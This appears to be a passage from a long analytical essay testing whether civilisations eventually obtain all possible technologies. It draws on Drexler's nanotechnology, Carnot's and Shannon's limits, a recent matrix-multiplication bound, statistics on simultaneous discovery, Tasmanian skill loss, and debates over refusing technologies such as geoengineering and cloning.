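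The best-known critic of Drexler's assemblers was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry. His first objection, known as "fat fingers," was that an assembler's fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so the fingers needed to control every atom in a reaction would not all fit around it. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Smalley later argued that working machines would have to resemble enzymes, the catalysts in living cells, more than Drexler's assemblers, and could work only in water. Drexler called both objections straw men and cited a 1994 statement by the chemist Alexander Klibanov that using enzymes in organic solvents removes several obstacles. They debated in *Chemical and Engineering News* in December 2003 without settling the matter. A 2006 National Academies review concluded that nanotechnology's future capabilities are difficult to predict, even though they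 can be calculated in theory.

Some programmable molecular assembly is possible, because it happens in every living cell. Deutsch's example is the ribosome, which joins amino acids into whichever protein a strand of RNA specifies. The dispute is about what such machines could make besides proteins, and in particular whether they could make stiff materials such as diamond quickly and with few errors. Smalley's objections count against some designs, but they do not show that the laws of nature rule out all of them. Drexler needed every step of at least one design to work, so an error in the chemistry of one step could invalidate the whole calculation.

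The essay *Theoretical Applied Science* defends Drexler against the complaint that nanotechnologists only talk. It says the critics judge his work as if it were ordinary engineering, with products due in a year or a decade, and that hopes of soon building assemblers distract from the work's real value. That is a fair defence of doing the calculations, but it doesn't show whether they are right. Whether an assembler of the kind Drexler described passes the second test remains open.

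### Is the list finite?

Even if the method worked perfectly, nobody could list every possible device, because a designer can always add another component. A list of capabilities could be much shorter, because a capability often has a maximum, and once people are close to it, further devices make little difference.

Sadi Carnot found the first famous maximum of this kind in 1824. A heat engine takes heat from something hot and gives up part of it to something cold. If the absolute temperatures are T_hot and T_cold, the engine can turn at most

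1 − T_cold / T_hot

of the heat into work. Between 900 and 300 kelvin the limit is two thirds, whether the engine uses steam, air or a fluid that nobody has thought of yet. An engineer can still raise the hot temperature or avoid heat engines altogether. A fuel cell turns chemical energy directly into electricity, so Carnot's formula does not apply to it.

Claude Shannon proved a similar limit for communication in 1948. A channel with bandwidth B and a ratio S/N of signal power to random noise can carry at most

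C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second with as few errors as one likes. With a bandwidth of one megahertz and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise, that is about 10 million bits a second. Shannon also proved that suitable codes exist for every rate below the limit, but his proof did not supply practical ones. Engineers got close only in the 1990s. So people knew the maximum for over forty years before they could nearly reach it.

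The newest example is matrix multiplication, where matrices are square tables of numbers. The school method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He then split larger matrices into four blocks, treated the blocks as single numbers, and used the same method to multiply the blocks themselves, which reduced the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries.

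By 2024, researchers had lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371. In October 2026 it fell to 9/4, or 2.25, for the complex numbers, one of many results from an internal model that OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the result to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Their proof starts with a way to multiply polynomials using few multiplications of numbers. Multiplying two ten-term polynomials term by term takes 100 multiplications, but one can instead evaluate both at 19 points, multiply the pairs of values, and recover the answer from those 19 products. The proof then turns such polynomial products, step by step, into matrix products.

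Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these steps can beat 9/4. Like the remark about the axle, that ruled out one approach and left the others open. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no approach can beat 9/4 and that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof is by contradiction. A faster method would make it possible to keep shrinking certain networks of small calculations that test whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem.

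The number 9/4 comes from a geometrical picture in which shared pieces of information have values that behave like distances. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) gives the figures for the critical shape, a tripod with three arms of length 1. Each pair of tips is 2 apart, so the three distances add up to 6. A bit shared by all three tips has a value of 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

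The lower bound surprised specialists. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often expressed extreme confidence that the exponent was 2, and that he had never expected proving anything above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field. Many experts had therefore believed that an impossible algorithm was possible.

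The theorem settles how the number of arithmetic operations grows. For large n, the best possible method needs about 4.8 times as many operations when n doubles, and no future discovery will reduce that to 4. At any particular size, the true minimum could still be anywhere in a wide range. According to Maier, the new paper shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 1,024 that is about 3 million, whereas Strassen's method uses about 280 million.

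A method with the right exponent isn't necessarily useful, either. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October argument is non-constructive and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Shpilka (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, but Maier expects no change to practical computing. The theorem also covers only the number of operations, so chip designers can still make each operation faster and use less energy. And a programmer may find a way to solve a problem without multiplying matrices.

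Maxima like these make a finite list more plausible. If being within 1% of the maximum counts as having a capability, people could finish improving heat engines or radio links. But a finite list also requires finitely many kinds of capability, which nobody has proved. Zhou's paper is a small example of how new kinds appear. It takes the 9/4 result as given and finds that a related exponent, for the hardest three-dimensional arrays of numbers, lies between about 1.155 and 1.195.

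Bostrom points out, in a discussion of whether history might repeat itself, that even a system with infinitely many states may have only finitely many that anyone could tell apart. If that holds for all the matter a civilisation can reach, the civilisation could make only finitely many changes to that matter that it would notice. The list of possible technologies would then be finite, but far too long for anyone to write down.

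### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that nobody can list all the possible technologies in advance. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. Anyone who could work out tomorrow's discoveries today would already have made them. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

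The matrix result fits his argument well. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls that after the October result, he expected either that somebody would improve on 2.25 or that a few weeks would pass without progress and he would begin to suspect 2.25 was the true value. It never occurred to him that someone would prove it. He compares this to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass, which people long believed was impossible without knowing what a proof of impossibility would look like.

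Gasarch's story also suggests a reply to Popper's argument. Gasarch thought 2.25 might be the right answer without being able to foresee the proof. Similarly, Tsiolkovsky did not know how to build a rocket that could leave the Earth, but he could still calculate that a suitable one would succeed. Popper's argument applies to the contents of a discovery, whereas people can often show that a capability is possible using physics they already know. Bostrom accepts that we may not foresee all possible technologies and says only that we can foresee many. Popper's argument does count against any claim to have a complete list, since some possible technologies presumably depend on undiscovered physics.

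The biologist Stuart Kauffman objects that no procedure could generate every use of an object, because the uses have no natural order and no last member. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, hold a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. He tells a similar story about tractors. Engineers found that the engine was too heavy for any chassis they tried, until somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis, a use nobody had listed for it.

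One reply to Kauffman is that a new use for an object often does something people could already do by other means. People could open containers and catch fish before there were screwdrivers, and the tractor's engine block did a job that a steel frame already did in other vehicles. A list of basic capabilities can therefore be much shorter than a list of uses, and Kauffman's examples mostly add to the list of uses.

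The reply works less well when a capability makes sense only within a way of life that does not exist yet. Double-entry bookkeeping, which Bostrom counts as a technology, lets a merchant see whether a business with debts in several cities is making a profit. Hunter-gatherers would have had no reason to list it and perhaps no words for it. Bostrom's conjecture could still be true, because it covers important capabilities whether or not anyone has named them. But if Kauffman is right, a civilisation that had obtained them all might have no way to know it.

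## Do the same inventions arrive whoever is looking?

Nobody can list undiscovered technologies, but historians can study past inventions and ask how much each depended on its inventor. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray submitted a competing design to the same office. Without Bell, the world would very probably still have got the telephone. Heilbroner relied on cases like this when he argued for a single sequence of inventions.

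Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if two or more people make it independently, and a singleton if only one person or team does. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples. They drew it from histories of the sciences and of practical inventions, and its cases run from 1420 to 1901, as Kelly (2010) notes in *Convergence*. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Daguerre and Talbot both invented ways to take photographs. Ogburn thought multiples happen because the existing culture supplies the parts, so once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to put a steam engine in a boat.

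The American sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper, which the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. Many may have only one discoverer because everyone else stopped looking once they read about the discovery. The chemist Henry Cavendish left much of his work unpublished, and other scientists later made the same discoveries.

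That argument also makes Merton's claim hard to refute, because he can explain any singleton as a multiple that publication cut short. The 1922 list also includes some people who did not work independently. It names five who used ether as an anaesthetic between 1842 and 1846, but two of them, James Robinson and Robert Liston, tried it in London in December 1846 because a letter from Boston had described William Morton's success there. Crawford Long is a better example of independent discovery, since he used ether in Georgia in 1842 and told few people about it.

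Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many able people a problem needs. Merton warned that if funders gave only one grant per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a time. He also thought that without a given scientific genius, others would eventually make the same discoveries, but it would take a considerable number of lesser scientists to do so.

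### The Poisson model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance alone would produce many multiples. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach for one of a thousand apples at random. Each apple gets one hand on average, but the hands don't spread themselves evenly. If the average is μ, the chance that exactly k hands land on a given apple is close to

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!,

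which is the Poisson distribution. With μ = 1, about 37% of the apples get no hand, 37% get one, 18% get two and 8% get three or more. Of the apples that somebody picks, 42% are multiples. The psychologist Dean Simonton later compared the same distribution with large historical collections of multiples.

Going by the model, many multiples and many misses can occur together. Anyone who looked only at the picked apples would be struck by how often two people had reached for the same one, but more than a third of the apples would still be on the tree.

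More rounds quickly reduce the number of apples left. If each remaining apple gets one hand on average in each round, 14% are left after two rounds, 5% after three and about 0.005% after ten. If all thousand men reach for the 368 apples that remain after the first round, each apple gets 2.7 hands on average and only about 24 are left after the second.

Real researchers, however, crowd around the same discoveries. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined Merton's collection of 264 multiples, Simonton's of 1,434, a set of 880 from research on protein structures, and one they compiled themselves. In all four, a few discoveries had many more independent finders than a Poisson distribution predicts.

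Their own collection depends on a measure known as the disruption index. For any paper, let N_i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_j the number that cite both, and N_k the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k).

The index is close to 1 when later researchers cite the new paper but not the work that came before it. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. They argue that the papers in a group displaced the same earlier work and therefore count as versions of one discovery. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reworked Kurt Gödel's 1931 result on the limits of mathematical proof.

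This is a loose use of "multiple", since two papers can build on the same famous source and discover different things. Li and colleagues found that a highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance, but a field such as molecular biology contains thousands of problems. Some of their cases also weren't independent. They cite the double helix, proposed in 1953 by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data.

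The index can also miss real twins, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. When one twin cites the other, every later paper that cites both counts toward N_j instead of N_i. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass cites the one in which François Englert and Robert Brout had independently reached the same idea. Its index is −0.27, but would be 0.28 without that citation. A search for papers above 0.2 would therefore miss one of the best-known multiples in physics.

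Kim and colleagues built a different measure, which uses the whole citation network to find pairs of papers that later researchers treat alike. They checked by hand the 80 most-cited papers it found in physics journals. Of these, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, and another 30 were cases where the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. The 80 came from a search for twins, so they are weak evidence of how common twins are.

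The long tail survives these objections because it also appears in the three collections that don't use the index. It matters because more apples stay on the tree when hands crowd around some of them. Suppose half the apples hang in plain view and attract 1.9 hands each on average, while the other half attract 0.1. The overall average is still one hand per apple, but 53% of the apples go unpicked in the first round, and after ten rounds 18% remain, nearly all of them from the neglected half. Historical data can't easily show how large the neglected share is, because two models can fit the same counts of discoveries made two or three times while implying different numbers of discoveries that everyone missed.

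### Measured rates

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed studies that start from all the work in a field and count how much of it was also done independently by someone else.

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63% said somebody had published their result before them at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of it happening at some point during a project was about 2.5%.

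Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better records, from the Protein Data Bank. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein submit it to the bank before they publish, usually in confidence. The bank therefore has a dated record of each team's finished work, even if the team wasn't first. From 1999 to 2017, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins. Hill and Stein counted closely related proteins as the same, so some of these cases may not be exact duplicates.

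Painter and colleagues instead looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers took up. They found 3,488. In 197 cases, or 5.6%, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Some authors will have used a new word in two of their own papers, so Clancy thinks 2% or 3% is more plausible.

Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to determine who had invented it first. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014, which is about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million patents it granted on applications filed over a similar period.

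The true rate of simultaneous invention is probably higher than that. Journals can credit two teams for one discovery, but Bikard points out in INSEAD Knowledge that the patent system gives the whole reward to one team, even if several had the idea at once. An inventor who learns that a rival is ahead therefore has good reason to drop the project without filing. Clancy also estimated how often inventors later reinvent something already patented. Examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of patents as a reason to reject a later application within roughly a decade. After allowing for claims that merely overlapped, Clancy calculated a reinvention rate of no more than 8% per decade, or 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this estimate, because some of those applicants had copied the earlier invention and other inventors will have given up after a quick search.

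All these studies count ordinary work, but important ideas attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

### Major inventions

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) deals only with important inventions. Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 that Wikipedia lists as historically significant, all from between 1800 and 1970, and looked for rivals to each. He counted three kinds of rival:

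- **A description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked.** Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs made one. He probably never built it, and the materials of the time would have defeated him.
- **A serious attempt.** Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, which was the right approach, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
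- **A success or near-success.** Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

Of the 190 inventions, 105 had a rival of some kind and 72 (38%) had a second success or near-success. The rates were similar for mechanical, chemical, electrical and medical inventions and didn't clearly change over time.

Potter excluded rivals who had plainly copied, such as Thomas Hancock, who developed his vulcanisation process after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But Potter often could not tell what rivals had known about each other's work, and he generally accepted historians' judgment that two efforts were independent.

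Potter's 38% can't be compared directly with the 2.9% for proteins, because the protein figure covers races that ran at nearly the same time, while Potter set no limit on how far apart two efforts could be. The two figures therefore don't show that major inventions are thirteen times as likely to have a twin. If the second success typically had to come within ten years, 38% would correspond to a little under 5% a year, which is still higher than the rate for ordinary research, but by much less.

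A high rate of multiples doesn't mean that inventions come promptly. Potter has since used the AI model Claude to work out how early each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared, and Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports the results. Most came soon after they became possible. Powered flight needed a light, strong engine, which put the earliest feasible date in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. But the stethoscope, reinforced concrete and general anaesthesia came very late. Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, but surgeons ignored the idea for over forty years. Long and Morton then separately turned to ether within four years of each other, which makes anaesthesia a multiple despite the delay.

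### How long would a missed idea stay missing?

A rate of simultaneous discovery gives a rough idea of how long the world would have waited for a discovery if its discoverer had never lived. Suppose a project takes a year and there is a 2.5% chance that someone else will find the idea first. If the researcher gives up and other people still have a 2.5% chance of finding it each year, the chance that nobody has found it after T years is 0.975^T. Clancy calculated this for a period of twenty years. The table extends the calculation to longer periods and other rates.

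| Chance of discovery per year | Missing after 20 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Clancy's illustration for an important idea) | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 2.5% (academic research) | 60% | 8% | practically 0% |
| 0.8% (later reinvention of patents) | 85% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.02% (patent interferences) | 99.6% | 98% | 82% |

At 2.5% a year, the average wait is 40 years. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity took about that long to be rediscovered. Mendel presented them in 1865, hardly anyone noticed, and three botanists arrived at them independently in 1900. A single case proves little, especially one that historians remember because the rediscovery happened.

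These numbers count against a fixed path. If two ideas each have a 2.5% chance a year, either could come first, and the gap between them could easily be decades. If they lead to different inventions, a rerun of history might look quite unfamiliar after a century. The numbers are much less of a problem for a fixed destination. A civilisation that still lacks 60% of its missed ideas after twenty years, but almost none after a thousand, ends up in about the same place, and Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline. Even the bottom row's 0.02% a year only delays discovery, since the missing share falls to about 14% after 10,000 years.

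This holds only if the rate doesn't fall too fast. If the 2.5% rate halved every twenty years, about half of the missed ideas would never be found. Clancy sees reasons the rate could rise or fall. As researchers fill in the area around a gap, somebody may become more likely to notice it. But the field may also move on, leaving fewer people with a reason to look there.

The table also uses the same rate for every idea, but the crowded apples suggest that rates may differ. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the positions of the branches and twigs are not. He worries most about important ideas that did not look important beforehand, because few people work on them. Potter answers that his list includes some inventions like this, such as electrical induction, and that the overall rate of multiples is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he didn't measure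 the rate for those inventions separately. His list also leaves out any idea that would have been important but that nobody has had.

### Scientists who lost touch

Separated communities are a more direct test, because neither side can simply read about the other's discoveries. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War, which divided scientists into two camps. According to Clancy, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell 85% from its pre-war level.

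Iaria and his co-authors translated paper titles into English and measured how similar their topics were. Before 1914, an American paper on electricity, for example, resembled its closest German counterparts about as much as its closest American ones. During the war, papers from opposing sides became less similar each year. This decline stopped once journals circulated freely again, but the two sides did not fully converge, and conferences that included both remained rare.

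So scientists who lost contact began to work on different things within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed path of discovery. However, a paper's title shows what somebody worked on, not what they found. The war may also have pushed the two sides towards different problems for reasons unrelated to the missing journals. And four years is too short to show whether both sides would eventually have made the same discoveries.

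The Cold War separation lasted longer. Borjas and Doran, whose work Clancy also describes, studied what happened to American mathematicians when the Soviet Union collapsed. Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold solved one of David Hilbert's famous problems and opened a new branch of geometry. Americans did much less in these subfields than you would expect from the size of their profession. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a Soviet mathematician told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems.

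A result that stays unknown on one side for twenty years is what we would expect from the 2.5% row of the table. But mathematicians on the two sides did sometimes make the same major discovery. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently showed that a large family of hard problems are equivalent, so that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Their result is the basis of the P versus NP question. Borjas and Doran also found that the arrival of Soviet ideas and mathematicians had rather little effect on the total number of American papers and the citations to them. Clancy suggests that the most important results may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that each side may have found them for itself. To tell these explanations apart, he suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many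 had an American counterpart.

### The Americas

A much longer experiment began when people reached the Americas from Asia, at least 15,000 years ago. They had almost no contact with the rest of the world until 1492, apart from a brief Norse settlement and perhaps some contact with Polynesians. The first arrivals did not farm, write or live in cities. Their descendants domesticated maize, potatoes and llamas, dug irrigation canals and built cities, and in Mesoamerica (Mexico and northern Central America) invented writing and a sign for zero. This is better evidence of convergence than any list of patents, because these inventors shared no journals, teachers or trade with inventors elsewhere.

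Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, makes a stronger claim, that separate continents converged on a set order of inventions. Mechanize's essay on automation uses the same kind of parallel. The evidence for a set order is weaker than the evidence for convergence. People in the Near East smelted copper well over a thousand years before anyone wrote, while people in Mesoamerica wrote for roughly a thousand years before they worked metal. In East Asia, hunter-gatherers made pots thousands of years before anyone there farmed, but the first farmers of the Near East went a long time without pottery. When one invention requires another, the order is the same everywhere, but many inventions don't require each other.

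Wheeled transport is the best-known invention that Mesoamerica lacked. Craftsmen there made small clay animals that rolled on wheels and axles, so they understood the principle, yet archaeologists have found no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no horses or oxen to pull one, and that much of the country was steep. This explanation is incomplete, because a wheelbarrow needs no animal. But the wheelbarrow isn't an obvious step either, since Europeans had carts for thousands of years before it became common there in the Middle Ages. As with Hero's steam engine, people had a working device but didn't develop it into a practical technology.

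Nobody can say whether Mesoamericans would have built carts in another thousand years, because the Spanish conquest cut short their independent development. The Old World also had more people, and more regions that could learn from one another, so its head start in iron and wheeled transport may show only that more people were looking for inventions. And some societies that lacked a device could do the same job another way. The Inca governed an empire of around ten million people without writing in the ordinary sense, and kept their accounts on knotted cords.

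### Tasmania

All the calculations above assume that discoveries are never lost. Tasmania may be an exception. Rising seas separated it from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and perhaps 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. In the 1970s the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that the islanders had lost skills during their isolation. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago, and people seem to have stopped eating scaly fish at about the same time.

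In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism. Suppose N people in each generation try to copy whoever is best at some craft. Most copies fall short by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread of β, and now and then a learner surpasses the teacher. In Henrich's model the skill of the best person changes, on average, by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

per generation. In a large group somebody is likely to do better than the teacher, and the craft improves. In a small one it decays. If α is seven times β, the break-even point is about 600 learners, but for a harder craft, with α nine times β, it is about 4,500. A group could thus keep its simple tools and lose its complicated ones without anyone choosing to give them up.

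Critics doubt that the Tasmanians lost anything by accident. They may have stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed them, and stopped eating fish because seals and shellfish gave more food for the same effort. The archaeological record is too thin to rule out either account, and the dispute continues.

If skills can disappear in the way Henrich described, a high discovery rate isn't enough for a civilisation to have every capability at once. Suppose people have a 2.5% chance each year of finding a skill they lack and a 0.5% chance of losing one they have. In the long run they will have that skill 2.5/(2.5 + 0.5), or about 83%, of the time. With a hundred independent skills like this, they would almost never have all of them at once. Writing and a large population both reduce the rate of loss, but the Tasmanians didn't have either.

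## Can a civilisation refuse a technology for good, or stop inventing?

Some of Henrich's critics think the Tasmanians gave up bone tools and fishing because they had better uses for their time. If so, a society can drop a technology by choice. The Technological Completion Conjecture would be false if a whole civilisation could do this permanently with even one important technology while it went on inventing other things. That technology would be a neglected capability.

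### Mechanize's argument

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that no civilisation can refuse an important technology for good. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

Barnett and colleagues argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They reason that technologies depend on one another in an order nobody designed, and that inventions tend to follow soon after their prerequisites. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. OpenAI trained its GPT-4 model in 2022, about two years after enough computing power became available, by their essay's estimate.

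They then argue, much as Dafoe did, that if a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, anyone who refuses it falls behind those who don't, so somebody will develop it. Finally, they explain why some bans have held. A country can do without nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams do nearly the same job at nearly the same price. But nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them.

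The claim that inventions come in a fixed order is the weakest part of the argument, since prerequisites determine only some of the order and isolated societies have invented things in different sequences. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it, because competition could make refusal impossible even if inventions could come in many different orders.

The nuclear example supports Barnett and colleagues only for humanity as a whole. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. Individual states can evidently refuse even a weapon with no equal, although some had a partial substitute in an ally's nuclear weapons. Humanity still acquired nuclear weapons, because preventing a technology requires everyone who could develop it to refuse.

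Barnett and colleagues give strong encryption as an example of a failed ban. In the 1990s the United States classed it as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a way to read messages. These efforts collapsed within five years because encryption software spread over the internet. They also mention the Catholic monarchies that tried to control printing and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery. In all three cases the technology already existed, and the authorities were trying to stop it from spreading. The cases are therefore good evidence that inventions are hard to contain, but much weaker evidence that people can't choose not to invent something.

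Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits their argument to technologies that pay off quickly. Bostrom's conjecture also covers important capabilities that give nobody a competitive advantage, and competition gives no reason to expect anyone to develop those. So far, people have refused to clone a person much more firmly than they have refused to develop the methods. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013 and announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018.

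### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, points out that the essay he criticises narrows its claim. At first the claim is that technologies in general emerge "almost spontaneously" once conditions are right, but by the end it covers only those that give a decisive advantage. Drago adds that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable if people judge the advantage afterwards, because they can then dismiss anything that nobody developed as unimportant. The objection is fair, though a determinist could meet it by naming the decisive technologies in advance.

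Drago's main example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, and now both can. The example fits the premise about substitutes better than Drago allows. If bans hold only where substitutes exist, people who want to give up a technology can start by developing a substitute for it. The Apollo programme, another of Drago's examples, shows that a government can get a technology early, but not that it can do without one.

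Drago also mentions a Greek geared device for predicting the movements of the heavens, which had no equal for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years. These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that inventions arrive promptly and in order. But people did eventually build complex clockwork and understand the concrete, so the examples are consistent with the claim that people eventually reach the same technologies.

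The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects to the premise about competition. Humanity is not a well-coordinated agent today, but Kulveit thinks it may be becoming one, and a civilisation that could act on shared intentions could choose which technologies to develop. Competition forces a state to develop a technology only while it has rivals with whom it can't make reliable agreements. Kulveit is right that the premise assumes such rivals, but agreements of this kind have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them.

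*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, uses the image of the stream to argue against inevitability, since some water has stayed frozen in glaciers for over a million years. Its human example is the Amish, who have kept their way of life despite all the incentives to modernise. But the Amish live in a country that develops the technologies they decline, so their refusal doesn't keep any capability from humanity.

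### What people have refused so far

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics, including fracking, gene drives and the genetic modification of humans. She notes that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

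AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* studies three refusals in detail and gives rough figures for them. The table also includes human cloning and one case from Grace's list.

| Technology | How long people have resisted it | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with reflective particles | Since 1974, less firmly since 2006 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Since 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
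| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Since 1974, with exceptions | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the covid pandemic |
| Human trials of strep A vaccines, in the US | 1970s to 2000s | Unknown, but the disease kills 500,000 people a year |
| Human cloning | About one generation | Unknown |

None of these refusals has lasted much more than sixty years, and most are partial. Many countries run nuclear reactors, for example. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that researchers deliberately infected volunteers in at least 60 trials between 1970 and 2018. Nearly twenty years after the American ban ended, there was still no licensed strep A vaccine, so the deaths from strep A are not due to the ban alone.

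Planetary cooling is the most striking case, because the technology looks so cheap. Aircraft would release particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit. For decades, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Opponents still stopped two attempts at outdoor experiments after 2010. Without experiments, nobody could show that the method was safe, which gave governments a reason not to act.

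This refusal now seems to be weakening. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop sunlight-reflecting particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Gruener (2026, *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*) sets out 45 research activities that would help determine whether anyone could use sunlight reflection responsibly. As of December 2026, the world had not decided whether to use it, according to Kushnir (2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*).

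How much these cases count against Mechanize depends on who would have gained. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation. A cooler planet would benefit everyone, including countries that paid nothing, so no state would pull ahead of its rivals by cooling it. A drug company that got a covid vaccine two months sooner would have saved many lives without necessarily earning much more. People have mostly refused technologies whose benefits are slow, widely shared or available in some other way, which is roughly what Barnett and colleagues would predict. But there may be many important capabilities of this kind, and the conjecture holds only if people obtain all of them.

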